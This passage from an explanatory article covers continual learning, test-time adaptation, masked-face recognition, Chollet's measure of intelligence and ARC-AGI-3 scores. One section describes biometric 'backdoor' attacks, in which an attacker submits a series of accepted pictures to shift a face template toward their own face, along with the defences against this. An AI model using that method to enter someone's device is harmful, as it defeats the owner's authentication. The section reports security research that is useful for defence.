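It's unclear how much this matters for face recognition. An operator who updates a network once a week would take 38 years to reach the 2,000th update. But the network in the second experiment fell behind after new classes had been added only eight times, with 200 passes through the data each time. Dohare and colleagues say plasticity loss may not occur with a small number of tasks.

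### What a perfect learner would have to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe asked what it would take to avoid forgetting completely. They start with any pass-or-fail test, such as rejecting no more than 1% of genuine travellers. For each dataset t, some parameter settings pass the test, and these form a set Sₜ. An optimal learner, in their sense, always has a setting that passes on every dataset so far:

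θₜ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

In the two-parameter example, if passing means having zero error, every setting with a = 1 passes on bare faces, whatever b is. Masked faces then require a + b = 3, so the learner has to move to a = 1 and b = 2. If the next dataset had required a + b = 7 instead, the learner would have had to move to a = 1 and b = 6. A learner that stores only its current setting has no record that b can change freely but a must stay at 1. To be ready for any next dataset, it has to store the whole set of settings that pass.

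Knoblauch and colleagues prove this in general under fairly mild conditions. They treat two settings as equivalent if they pass and fail on exactly the same possible datasets. An optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that the past data haven't ruled out. They call this perfect memory. The learner can't discard anything that might affect a later choice, though it doesn't necessarily have to keep every photograph. The requirement is this strict because almost any dataset could come next, so a developer who knows that only masks are coming can keep less information.

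The other main result is that an optimal learner has to solve a problem at least as hard as deciding whether two sets of settings overlap. When the sets can have complicated enough shapes, this is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

The paper's main example of this is open to doubt, however. It uses a linear model whose predictions must all fall within a fixed distance of the right answers. These conditions are linear inequalities, so anyone who had kept all the data could use linear programming to find a solution that satisfies them all, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. The hardness result is easier to accept for neural networks, but fitting one perfectly to arbitrary data is NP-hard even when all the data are available from the start. Retraining from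 scratch therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty, though it does meet the memory requirement, because the developer still has the data.

Practical methods run in a reasonable time because they don't guarantee success on every sequence of datasets, though they may work well on the sequences that occur in practice. Replay comes closest to perfect memory, since the stored examples approximate all the earlier data. Elastic weight consolidation assumes that the settings that pass lie in a simple, rounded region around the last one. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this assumption is usually badly wrong, and that this explains why replay was more reliable in earlier comparisons, especially over many tasks.

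### Updating large language models

A developer can retrain a face recognition network from scratch in days. For the large language models behind chatbots, Dohare and colleagues say each full retraining may cost millions of dollars. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for cheaper ways to add knowledge or skills to these models without erasing old ones.

The training method strongly affects how well an updated model keeps its older skills. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods by training a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning,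 the older skills hardly changed as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar results on the new task but damaged the older skills. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older skills.

They found that one quantity predicts forgetting well: how much the model's answers on the new task differ from those it gave before training. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the inputs x:

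KL = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log[ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

Here π₀ gives the probability of each answer y before training and π gives it afterwards.

To study this, they trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and accepted any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that, shown a 4, the network initially answers "4" half the time, "8" a tenth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. It could learn to be right 99% of the time by answering "4" in 82.5% of cases and "8" in 16.5%, or by answering "8" in 98% and "4" in 1%. The divergence is about 1.2 for the first solution and 3.2 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends to find the first kind because it strengthens answers the network already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can produce either kind, depending on the labels.

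In the digit experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and with the language models it explained 71%. Changes in the parameters predicted forgetting much less well. Even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, the changes explained only 58% of the variation in the digit experiment. They also made supervised fine-tuning forget less than reinforcement learning by choosing the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning. They don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a correct answer that the model never gives.

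Another approach is to change only a tiny part of the model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few for each piece of text. When a new fact arrives, their method ranks the slots by a score:

score = (slot's share of all accesses for the new fact) · log[ (N + 1) / (n + 1) ]

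N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every batch uses has a score of zero, so training does not change it. If only nine batches use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and keeps everything else fixed.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on other general knowledge questions. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. With sparse updates, it fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The model forgot more when they updated every memory slot that the new text used, so having a memory layer wasn't enough by itself.

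Their model had only 1.3 billion parameters and included the memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to language models after their main training. It also reports minimal forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged the model's ability to solve math word problems.

A language model can also help to write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The system then fine-tunes the model on that list, and reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 32.7% of questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It answered 47.0% correctly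 with SEAL, compared with 46.3% after training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL makes updates more effective but doesn't prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one update after another, the model got gradually worse at questions about earlier passages. The method is also slow, because testing each list means fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of training used 50 passages with five lists each, which would take about two to three hours to test one list at a time. The name "self-adapting" is also slightly overstated. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that the model chooses only the training data and some settings, while the procedure that changes its parameters stays fixed.

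*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a more fundamental redesign, in which some parts of a model update often to take in recent information and others update rarely to preserve older knowledge. The paper reports that Hope, a model built on this idea, is better at continual learning. It also describes forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. This fits the theorem on perfect memory and suggests that different update speeds can improve the choice of what to forget but can't eliminate the need to forget.

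### Is it better to retrain on everything?

Most of these experiments on language models compare new ways of fine-tuning with older ones. A harder test is to compare the new methods with retraining a model from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe such retraining as the usual way to add a substantial amount of new data.

The amount of computation full retraining takes depends on how often the developer does it. Suppose a company has 12 million photographs and receives another million every month. If it fine-tunes the network each month on only the new photographs, it processes 12 million in a year, not counting repeated passes. Retraining on everything would mean processing 222 million if done monthly, but only 42 million if done every six months. If the photographs change slowly, retraining twice a year is probably the better choice, since it avoids most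 of the forgetting and takes 3.5 times as much computation as monthly fine-tuning.

Sequential updates make more sense when the company has had to delete the old photographs, when a full retraining is too expensive, or when conditions change too quickly to wait six months, as they did for French electricity forecasts during lockdown. A company that still has its old data can also do both, fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new photographs when something urgent happens and retraining from scratch later.

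## Can a deployed model adapt without labelled data?

A deployed model can adapt to some shifts without labels, and in short tests this often removes a large share of its errors. In longer tests, many methods leave the model less accurate than it was originally, because it trains on its own wrong predictions. Face ID on the iPhone adapts in a more limited way by updating the stored data about the owner's face. This works for gradual changes such as a growing beard, but not for a sudden change such as a mask.

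### What a rejection reveals

A border gate's rejections come without labels, so a developer who wanted to train on them would have to guess which were mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people use a gate in a week and ten of them are impostors. The system rejects all ten, along with 5% of genuine travellers, so about 500 of its 510 rejections are wrong. A developer who labelled every rejection a mistake would be right 98% of the time, but training on those labels would also teach the network to accept the ten impostors.

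An officer who checks rejected travellers could label only the rejections. Nobody checks the people the gate lets through, so a false match normally gets no label.

Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled inputs. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons to adapt this way. A company may distribute a model without its training data to protect privacy or profit, and the model has to keep working before anyone can collect and label new examples.

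### How Tent works

Tent, short for "test entropy", adjusts a classifier so that it becomes more confident about the new inputs. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the model's predicted probability for class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction, 0.50 for 80–20 and 0.06 for 99–1. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because confident predictions are more often right, and because corrupting a picture tends to raise the entropy.

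Tent changes less than 1% of the parameters, all of them in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network:

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ · x̄ + β

For each batch of pictures, the method goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each signal from the current batch, instead of using the values from training.
2. Make the predictions and calculate their average entropy.
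3. Move γ and β a little in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

On small pictures with severe artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the first step alone cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%, and the full method cut it to 14.3%.

### When confidence is misplaced

Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and a batch contains three dogs in fog. The model gives the first two an 80% probability of being a cat and the third 40%, so only the third answer is right. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the method adjust a single number b, which it adds to each picture's score z, the logarithm of the odds that it shows a cat. One step of entropy minimisation is then:

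new b = old b + η · average of [z · p · (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability of "cat", z includes the current b, and η is the step size. Each picture pushes b up if its p is above 50% and down if it is below. The two confident mistakes push b up more than the less confident correct answer pushes it down. After four steps on the same batch with η = 1, the probabilities are 87%, 87% and 53%. The average entropy has fallen from 0.56 to 0.49, as intended, but all three answers are now wrong.

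If the three pictures had shown cats, the same four steps would have corrected the only mistake. The method helps when the confident predictions are mostly right. But we can't tell from the unlabelled pictures whether they are, as the impossibility results for adaptation suggest.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Tent sometimes reduced errors and sometimes increased them. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent lowered its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also did not improve results on two test sets that other researchers had made by repeating the original collection procedure for well-known datasets. Those shifts were natural, unlike the artificial damage on which Tent did well.

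### Why Tent doesn't carry over to faces

Tent needs a probability for each class, which a face recognition network in use doesn't produce. The network's only classes were the people in its training data, so there would be no point in making it more confident about which of them matches a new traveller.

Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) point out in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that only a fraction of the people a real system photographs are enrolled in its gallery. If an operator treated the enrolled people as classes and minimised entropy over them, the system would become more certain that a stranger is one of them.

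One could also convert the similarity score into a probability that two photographs match, with 50% at the threshold. The invented network that relied on the nose and mouth gave masked Anna a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50, so an update that made it more confident would lower her score further. Idemia's older algorithm rejected most genuine travellers in masks. With an algorithm like that, most updates from such travellers would have reinforced a mistake.

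The first step of Tent needs no classes, so a developer could apply it to a face network with suitable normalisation layers. But this step needs a batch of pictures, and a gate checks one traveller at a time. It would also change the network's scores, and the operator set the threshold for the old ones.

### Adapting for a long time

Mistakes can accumulate if a method keeps adapting. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent on small pictures from 100 classes, with 15 kinds of image damage applied one after another. Its error rate rose from 37.2% on the first kind to 90.4% on the last. Without adaptation, the original model's error rate on the last kind was 41.2%.

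Their own method, CoTTA, ended at 33.5%. Its student network learns from the predictions of a teacher network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · student

CoTTA's teacher model is a moving average of the student's parameters. It changes slowly, so one bad batch does less harm. When the original model is unsure about a picture, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over many altered copies of it. After each update, it restores a random 1% of the student's parameters to their original values.

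In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that such tests were too short. They built streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of damage fades out as another fades in. The table shows the share of pictures each method classified correctly at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ for each batch only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
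| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at every level. Recalculating μ and σ afresh for each batch was safer because errors don't accumulate between batches. EATA, which penalises moving parameters away from their original values, also remained stable here.

RDumb ignores predictions that are uncertain or too similar to earlier ones, and restores all the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. Press and colleagues found that adaptation reached its best accuracy after only about 12,500 pictures, so the model spends about a fifth of each cycle recovering from the reset. In their trials, the interval made little difference to accuracy, which was 46.0% with resets every 500 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

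RDumb matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark in the study, but it can reduce a network's accuracy. On the hard streams, one of the nine network designs tested classified 8.0% of pictures correctly with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

### Better resets and a fixed teacher

Work from 2026 has improved on the fixed schedule. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its predictions begin to concentrate on a few classes, which is a typical sign of collapse. They measure this with:

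C = Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

Here p̄_c is the probability of class c from the average scores of a batch. With two classes, C is −0.69 if the average is evenly split and 0 if it falls entirely on one class. When C rises above its running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it restores.

On the hard streams, the new method raised the accuracy of ROID, an adaptation method from 2024, from 12.5% to 22.2%. Resetting at fixed intervals raised it only to 15.4%. On the easy streams, the new method raised accuracy from 49.9% to 51.4%, while resetting at fixed intervals lowered it slightly, to 49.7%.

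A batch that really contains mostly one class can trigger an unnecessary reset. Lim and colleagues found that these resets helped in their test, because a one-sided batch is a poor basis for training anyway. Recent methods without resets can still collapse. In the same comparison, PALM, a 2025 method, got only 1.6% right on the easy streams, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted model.

CoTTA's teacher is another source of collapse. With the usual α of 0.999, the original parameters make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's trainable parameters fixed instead.

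In one experiment, Sójka and colleagues used CoTTA's training signal without its other safeguards. The unadapted model classified 18.0% of pictures correctly. With an averaged teacher, the student classified 27.3% correctly over one pass through 15 kinds of damage, but only 7.9% over 20 passes. With a fixed teacher, it classified 28.8% correctly over one pass and 31.3% over 20. They therefore dispute the view, which they attribute to the survey by Maharana and colleagues, that the teacher-student design itself prevents collapse.

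Slower averaging only postpones the problem. With α at 0.9999, the full CoTTA method beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100, so a method that looks stable in a test may still fail in a longer run.

### Adapting in time

Most of these tests let a method take as long as it needs before the next pictures arrive. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested nine methods with time limits. In one scenario, pictures arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses those it can't process in time. Its useful accuracy is:

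useful accuracy = share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches

If the unadapted model processes every batch, a method that processes only half of them must be twice as accurate on those to match it overall. Other scenarios penalise delay or limit the total time for adaptation.

The method that won most often without time limits lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons, and no other method won consistently. At a border gate, a slow method would lengthen the queue rather than make the system miss travellers.

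These benchmarks all test object recognition, mostly on artificially damaged pictures. They are good evidence that self-training can collapse, but they can't show how often it would collapse in a face recognition system.

### Updating the template instead

Face recognition products can adapt by updating a person's stored embeddings, called the template, without changing the network. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways Face ID does this. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new embedding, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a match fails narrowly and the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone takes another picture and adds its embedding to the enrolled data. It discards this embedding if the user stops matching against it or after a limited number of matches.

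The passcode acts as a label because it is good evidence that the near miss was the owner. A successful match has no such independent check, so an update made after one relies on the system's own output. Apple's Optic ID, which recognises people by their irises, also updates its template after each successful authentication, which helps it cope with changes in pupil size caused by lighting.

Template updating can follow gradual changes. In the earlier cosine similarity examples, a threshold of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two embeddings. Suppose a man grows a beard that moves his embedding by 15 degrees a week, always in the same direction. After five weeks it is 75 degrees from the original, a similarity of 0.26, so a system with a fixed template rejects him. If the system adds a new embedding every week, his latest embedding is only 15 degrees from the previous week's,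 a similarity of 0.97.

A mask changes the face all at once. With a mask on, Anna has a similarity score of only 0.31 (an angle of 72 degrees), so the system rejects her on the first day and has no accepted picture from which to update the template. Entering her passcode after the rejection allows an update only if her score was close enough to the acceptance threshold. If the minimum for an update were 0.40, her 0.31 wouldn't qualify, however often she entered the code. Apple eventually added a separate option for masks, based on the area around the eyes.

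Updating the template with a masked picture would also risk false matches between people in masks. If Anna's template included her mask, Ben could unlock her phone by wearing one.

A border gate has less opportunity to update anything, since a traveller may not use the same gate again for years.

### Learning from the wrong person

A system that learns from the faces it accepts can reinforce its own mistakes. If it accepts somebody who resembles the owner and adds that person's embedding to the template, it will accept the same person more easily next time. Somebody who looks similar and knows the passcode could unintentionally cause the same problem by entering it after a near miss.

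An attacker could deliberately submit a series of pictures that the system accepts, gradually extending the template towards the attacker's own face. The attacker can then use the device without a disguise, and the owner notices little because the system still accepts her. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied such attacks. In simulations, they succeeded within ten attempts in more than 70% of cases if the attacker knew which network the system used, and in about 15% if not.

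The attack relies on the same property that helps the man with the beard. Each new picture is close enough to the existing template to be accepted, and the update rule doesn't limit how far a long series of small changes can move the template.

### The price of defences

An operator can limit this risk in several ways, but most of them also make the system slower or less able to adapt:

- Set a stricter threshold for updates than for access. A wrong person is then less likely to enter the template, but so is the owner on a day when she looks different. Lovisotto and colleagues say that current systems generally use the same threshold for both, so that they can keep up with changes.
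- Ask for a second proof of identity before each update. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, requires a PIN or password for this. It is a strong check, but it takes away some of the convenience of face recognition.
- Discard updates after a while, as Face ID does. This limits how long a mistake can last, much like RDumb's resets, but the system may have to learn a lasting change again.
- Limit failed attempts. Face ID requires the passcode after five, according to Apple, which makes repeated trials harder for an attacker but also stops an owner whom the phone keeps rejecting.
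- Refuse updates that move the template too far from its earlier position. This stops a gradual takeover, but it can also exclude a new beard.

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a more selective check. They calculate the direction from the centre of the template to each new embedding and measure the angle between consecutive directions. Embeddings of an attacker's pictures tend to lie in the same direction, while the owner's vary more randomly. The check detected more than 99% of attacks by the second picture.

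It also refused legitimate updates. The researchers set the limit so that the share of attack updates it missed equalled the share of legitimate updates it refused. Depending on the network, that share was between 5.4% and 7.9% across all legitimate changes, and between 11.3% and 14.6% when people put on glasses or sunglasses. It may refuse more updates when changes are gradual, because the researchers put each person's legitimate pictures in random order, and pictures of a beard on consecutive days would resemble each other more.

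Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that glasses caused the most trouble because sunglasses were rare in the networks' training data, so the networks hadn't learned to ignore them. Masks were even rarer before 2020. Even if a phone had accepted its owner in a mask, a check of this kind might well have flagged the new pictures as an attack.

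## How far is this from general learning?

General learning means becoming good at unfamiliar tasks with little experience and no task-specific engineering. Retraining for masks falls well short of this, because engineers did most of the adapting. But people aren't especially good at recognising masked faces, and in 2026 a language model learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical human player.

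### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned this idea into a formal definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also help with other things, whereas a chess program may be useless at everything else.

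Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows about a task at the start), its experience (the relevant new information it receives) and the generalisation difficulty (how much new situations demand beyond what training required).

He measures all of these by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it may use t. Let Sol be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and TrainSol the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples. Then:

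priors P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol)

generalisation difficulty GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

Experience E adds up how much each training step could shorten the part of the solution that the system still lacks, again divided by H(Sol). The system's intelligence over a range of tasks is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill required, ω is the value of reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of each course of training C that gets the system there.

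For example, suppose the shortest adequate program for recognising masked people has 1,000 bits. A learner starts with 200 relevant bits and receives 300 more in training, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.3. If TrainSol and the initial system together provide all but 400 of the program's bits, GD is 0.4 and the final fraction is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For a slower learner that needs 600 bits of experience to reach the same skill, the fraction is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

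Suppose a developer adds drawn masks to the training photographs, and the shortest program that handles those photographs also handles the travellers at the gate. Then GD and the fraction are both zero, however accurate the network becomes. In reality, drawn masks differ from real ones, so some difficulty remains, but the learner gets less credit when the developer prepares the data better.

Chollet uses three points on a line to show why the shortest rule that fits the training data may fail later. The training data contain a point at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". A very short program could fit both by answering "true" only for positive numbers, but it would mislabel a new point at −0.1 whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.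 Preparing for new situations can therefore require keeping information that seems useless at the time.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no program can find H(s) for every s. Chollet presents the definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Oddly, the formula would also give a pupil no credit for a subject if her lessons covered every situation in the exam, even if she learned it very quickly.

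### Who adapted to the masks?

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. A training procedure for games is a learner, and the finished network that plays one game is what he calls a skill program. The frozen network at a border gate is also a skill program. It still turned masked faces into embeddings, but nothing in it detected that anything was wrong. Engineers noticed the failure, thought of drawing masks on old photographs, decided how to weigh masked faces against bare ones, and released a new network. The training procedure only fitted parameters to the data they had prepared.

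He also separates two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation means handling situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer. If a network trained on drawn masks recognises a stranger in a real mask, that is only system-centric generalisation, because its developer knew that masks were coming.

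By this standard, NIST's July 2020 test, which took developers by surprise, is more informative about generalisation than its November one. The best algorithms still did well on it, and larger networks coped better with masks even without mask training. These networks had learned something about faces that went beyond the pictures they were trained on. (A company might have trained on scarves or sunglasses before the pandemic, so the July results may flatter some of them.)

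Even so, Chollet would probably call this local generalisation, his term for handling new examples of a known task. A network that recognises faces in masks, scarves and sunglasses would still be limited to recognising faces. Broad generalisation means coping with a category of tasks, including situations the developers couldn't foresee. His example is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

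People need teachers too, and nobody thinks less of a pupil because somebody else chose the exercises. Chollet's formula allows for this, since better training can bring out more of a learner's intelligence. But a pupil who keeps getting wrong answers can usually tell that something has changed and ask for help, and the face recognition system had no way of doing either.

### How well do people recognise masked faces?

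People also had considerable trouble with masks, which complicates the contrast with machines. Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, showed participants two photographs at once and asked whether they showed the same person. Participants did much worse when surgical masks were drawn on the photographs. Their performance fell by the same amount whether one face or both wore a mask, and by about as much for familiar faces as for unfamiliar ones.

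*The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition* used photographs of people in real masks and found a smaller loss. Compared with pairs of bare faces, accuracy fell by 3.5% for familiar faces and 7.5% for unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that real masks preserve more of the face's structure than drawn ones. Sunglasses reduced accuracy as much as masks did for familiar faces and slightly less for unfamiliar ones.

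People are also fairly poor at matching unmasked faces of strangers. According to *Face masks versus sunglasses*, they typically get 80% to 90% of simple pairs right, and fewer when the photographs were taken at different times and places.

Freud, Stajduhar and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemic masks the way people perceive faces*, gave 496 adults an adapted version of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, an established test of face perception, with masked and unmasked faces. Masks reduced performance substantially. They also changed how people perceived the faces, making it harder to take in a face as a whole, as people normally do.

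### Experts against software

Damer and colleagues' *Masked Face Recognition* compares people and machines on the same collection of photographs. Each of its 12 experts judged 40 same-person pairs and 120 different-person pairs in each condition. With a real mask on the probe and a tight crop of the face, the experts' equal error rate was 2.6%, between those of ArcFace and the commercial product.

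The overlap between same-person and different-person scores also grew similarly. The Fisher discriminant ratio fell from 104.7 to 22.9 for the experts and from 145.2 to 29.9 for the commercial product, a factor of between four and five in both cases.

The experts did worse at stricter limits on false matches. With at most one false match in a thousand, they would have rejected 10.7% of genuine pairs, while the product rejected 1.6%. The experts' figure is rough because they could only choose whole numbers from 0 to 10 and judged far fewer pairs than the software. They were also developers of biometric systems, so officers who check passports every day might have done better or worse.

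Drawn masks were easier than real ones for these experts, with an equal error rate of 1.6%. This conflicts with the explanation offered for the smaller loss with real masks in the study of masks and sunglasses. The two studies used different masks, photographs and tasks, so it isn't clear which kind of mask is harder for people in general.

People and software also make some of the same mistakes. *Two face masks are better than one* found that participants were more inclined to answer "different people" when only one face had a mask. For pairs showing the same person, they did better when both faces had masks or neither did. Many algorithms in NIST's tests also did better on same-person pairs with two masks than with one, but most of them made more false matches with two. People were about equally accurate on pairs showing different people, whether one face had a mask or both did.

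### Did people improve with practice?

By 2022, people had seen masked faces almost every day for two years. Freud and colleagues published a follow-up that year whose title reports no improvement "despite extensive natural exposure". The full title of *Face masks versus sunglasses* also refers to limited effects of time. *Lesson learned from the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a German comparison in which adults tested in July 2021 were no better at reading emotions, with or without masks, than other adults tested in May 2020. According to its own title, toddlers did learn to read emotions behind masks earlier, so age may matter.

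Some of the evidence is positive. *Visual exposure to masked faces*, an exploratory study conducted during the pandemic, reports that seeing masked faces helped participants recognise people they knew personally, but not famous people. It also cites a more recent study that found that people recognised masked faces faster and more accurately after the pandemic.

Labels could explain part of this pattern. When a colleague walks into the office in a mask, her voice and her desk soon confirm who she is, so each meeting pairs her masked face with the right name. Nothing confirms who a masked stranger on a train is, so a person who sees thousands of them is in much the same position as a border gate that processes thousands of unlabelled travellers. The study didn't compare labelled and unlabelled exposure, so this is only a possible explanation.

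The human studies suggest that face recognition in adults is a specialised skill that everyday exposure changes slowly. They don't show that people are poor general learners. The participants had to judge photographs and couldn't hear a voice or, as border officers did in 2020, ask somebody to lower a mask. Few people tried to practise, and Damer and colleagues leave open whether explicit training would help. Most importantly, the tests covered only one skill. The engineers who repaired the software may have been as bad as anyone else at recognising masked strangers, but they worked out within months how to make machines better at it.

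### Learning from the prompt

Large language models can adapt in a way that an ordinary face network can't. Suppose a user types "lamp → pmal, stone → enots, river →". A capable model answers "revir", although nobody told it to reverse the letters. Its answer comes from the probability

p(y | x, examples, θ)

where x is the new word, y is the answer and θ stands for the parameters, which stay the same throughout. The examples change the signals that pass through the network and so change the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the user opens a new conversation without the examples, the model no longer has the rule. Fine-tuning instead changes θ, so its effects last.

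In Chollet's framework, a model that adapts to the text in its prompt resembles a skill program with a working memory, which can carry information from one situation to the next and adapt within a task. One could also call the whole model a learner if one treats the prompt text as the system's changing state. Either way, the model adapts quickly without a new training run, and it can't overwrite old skills because its parameters don't change.

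A multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, could in principle learn about masks this way. An operator could show it ten pairs of photographs, each with one masked face and labelled as the same person or different people, then ask about an eleventh pair. A fair test would need to fix the false match rate, compare the model's errors with and without the ten examples, and use a face covering that was rare in training. Photographs from after 2020 contain many masks, so a new model that recognises masked people may have learned to do so in training.

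### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in unfamiliar environments more directly. This benchmark from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, consists of turn-based games on a screen (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The designers try to keep prior knowledge from deciding the result, so the games rely only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which psychologists believe people have from early in life. It includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist when nobody touches them and that some things pursue goals. Knowing a lot of history or chemistry should not help.

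The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level a system completes, it receives

(human actions / system's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count more. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. This penalises trying everything until something works.

People with no prior experience of the games solved all 135 environments. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. After a rescoring in April, the best result was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The table shows how quickly scores changed. The middle column gives results in ARC Prize's official test setup, and the last column gives those with the memory features that OpenAI provides for its own models.

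| Model | Official setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores from March and September may not be strictly comparable. At launch, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes the standard as the median player who completed the level, which is easier to match. But the April rescoring raised Opus 4.6's score only from 0.25% to 0.50%, so changes in scoring can't explain most of the rise.

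### Why one model has two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its hidden reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning. It also shortens older parts of a long conversation instead of dropping them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

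The two headline figures are each harness's best result across six levels of reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "max", Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with it set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, which was also cheaper and about 3.7 times faster than the Standard harness.

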